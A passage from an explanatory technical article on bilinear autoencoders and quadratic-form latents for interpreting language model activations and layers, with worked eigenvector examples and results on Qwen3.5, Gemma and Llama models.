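where the pairs in front give each square's weights for the two outputs. For the input (1, 1), this gives 2.01 and 1.02 instead of 2 and 1. Replacing 100 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 0.001 brings it closer still. However, the first output is now a small difference between two huge terms, and neither term explains it. A search for readable components in B would have to exclude such solutions, for example by penalizing large weights.

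Arefin and colleagues' results concern how many terms a layer needs and don't identify the terms a trained layer has learned. Researchers searching for those terms could use the tensor similarity measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues to check candidate decompositions. In August 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* described interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods and discussed only three substantive works on it.

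### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, learned a shared dictionary of overlapping quadratic forms from a language model's activations instead of decomposing the weights of an MLP layer. Their method therefore works on models with SwiGLU layers, such as Qwen3, but it describes patterns in the activations, not how a layer computes its output.

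A bilinear autoencoder represents each dictionary entry, or latent, by a symmetric matrix D_i. The activation of the latent is z_i = xᵀD_ix. Since this number is the same for x and −x, the autoencoder can't recover x itself. It reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of x:

xxᵀ ≈ Σ z_i D_i

A symmetric matrix over 1,024 inputs has 524,800 independent entries. A dictionary of 8,192 latents can't reproduce every such matrix, so training has to select the most useful combinations.

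Dooms and Gauderis avoid building these large matrices during training. The squared reconstruction error equals

|x|⁴ − 2 Σ z_i² + Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j K_ij

where K_ij is the dot product of D_i and D_j, treated as lists of numbers. If each latent is a product of two linear functions, K_ij follows directly from the dot products of their weight vectors.

They also add a penalty that favors latents with strong activations on only a few inputs. For each latent, the penalty is based on the ratio between the sum of the activations' magnitudes over a batch and the square root of the sum of their squares. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't change this ratio, so a latent can't avoid the penalty by becoming inactive.

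PolySAE, another recent method that starts from activations, keeps the linear encoder of a standard SAE and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, these terms let it distinguish a compound concept from the mere co-occurrence of its parts.

### Atomic, composite and unrestricted latents

In May 2026, Dooms, Gauderis and two coauthors compared three kinds of latents in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*:

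- An atomic latent is a single square, (w_i·x)².
- A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few squares from a list that all latents share.
- An unrestricted latent can combine any number of squares from the list.

The list had 16,384 entries, and a composite latent used about 16 of them on average. The published code differs slightly from these definitions. It builds even atomic latents from products of two linear functions, which have two eigenvectors unless their weight vectors are parallel.

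The eigenvectors of a composite latent show which inputs activate it. Suppose that the shared list contains the overlapping vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows two composites and the curve on which each has an activation of 1 (the eigenvectors are not scaled to length one):

| Composite | Eigenvectors | Eigenvalues | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w_1·x)² + (w_2·x)² | (2, 1) and (1, −2) | 1.6 and 0.4 | Ellipse |
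| (w_1·x)² − (w_2·x)² | (3, −1) and (1, 3) | 0.8 and −0.8 | Hyperbola |

The axes of each curve point along the eigenvectors. For an activation of t, the ellipse extends √(t/λ_i) from the origin along q_i, so the larger eigenvalue gives the shorter axis. Here t = 1, and the distances are 0.79 and 1.58. The hyperbola crosses only the axis with the positive eigenvalue, at a distance of 1.12. In higher dimensions the curves become ellipsoids and hyperboloids, which extend unchanged along every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero.

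Neither w_1 nor w_2 is an eigenvector of either composite. The dictionary's components can thus overlap, but the eigenvectors of each composite are still perpendicular.

The researchers describe a sum of squares as detecting both patterns together. This is only loosely true, because a strong enough response to either pattern alone puts the input outside the ellipse, where the activation is high.

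### Reconstruction and rank in Qwen 3.5

The researchers trained autoencoders on every second layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose activations have 1,024 entries. In every layer they tested, unrestricted latents had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by composite and then atomic ones. They found similar results for Gemma-3-1B. Reconstruction was much worse for Llama-3.2-1B because its activations have twice as many entries as Qwen's and the researchers did not enlarge the dictionary.

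They take this ordering as evidence that composites capture structure that single squares miss. But every atomic latent is also a possible composite, and every composite is a possible unrestricted latent, so the lower error comes partly from having fewer constraints.

A 2025 experiment by Dooms and Gauderis is more informative because it added a constraint, forcing the activations of 16,384 latents through a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures. Reconstruction improved in all but the first layers of Qwen3-0.6B. This could mean that groups of latents belong together, as they suggest. The mixing might also correct for overlap between latents, which makes the basic autoencoder count shared patterns more than once.

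The restriction strongly affected the number of important eigenvectors. In layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, five eigenvectors captured most composite latents well, and many needed fewer, while unrestricted latents consistently had high rank. The researchers conclude that low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless training requires it. The composites' low rank is therefore not evidence that an ordinary bilinear layer would have only a few important eigenvalues per output.

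To interpret a composite, they plotted activations along its top three eigenvectors. One latent responded positively to "for instance" and "for example" and negatively to "for" in other contexts. Another distinguished "in" before a time from "in" before a place. They picked these examples by hand and did not test whether changing a latent affects the model's behavior.

### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

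The 2026 experiments also compared autoencoders trained with sparsity penalties of different strengths. Individual latents agreed with their closest counterparts by only 15 to 50 percent, but the subspaces spanned by the full dictionaries agreed by more than 90 percent when the sparsity settings were similar.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that one dictionary contains the latents x₁² and x₂², and another contains

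(x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2

The two dictionaries give the same reconstruction for every input, but no latent in one has a similarity above 0.71 with any latent in the other. An analyst would find two separate squares in the first dictionary, and a circle and a saddle in the second. The ambiguity resembles that of a degenerate eigenspace, except that it mixes whole quadratic forms instead of eigenvectors. An analyst who prefers single squares would choose the first dictionary, but nothing in the reconstruction supports that preference.

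In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis found that two basic autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds had over 99 percent overall similarity. It was significantly lower between the densest and sparsest autoencoders, so even the subspace depends to some extent on the penalty.

### Applying a learned dictionary to a bilinear layer

These dictionaries could also provide shared components for a bilinear layer. If an autoencoder trained on the layer's inputs reconstructs xxᵀ as Σ z_i D_i, the layer's output along u is approximately

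xᵀQx ≈ Σ z_i tr(QD_i)

where tr again stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The latents are the same for every output direction, and only their weights tr(QD_i) change. For an atomic latent, this weight is w_iᵀQw_i, the layer's output along u when the input is w_i.

Neither autoencoder paper tests this combination. Unlike the eigendecomposition, it would be approximate and would depend on the autoencoder's training data. A small average reconstruction error would not guarantee an accurate output, because Q might give large weights to the products the autoencoder reconstructs badly.
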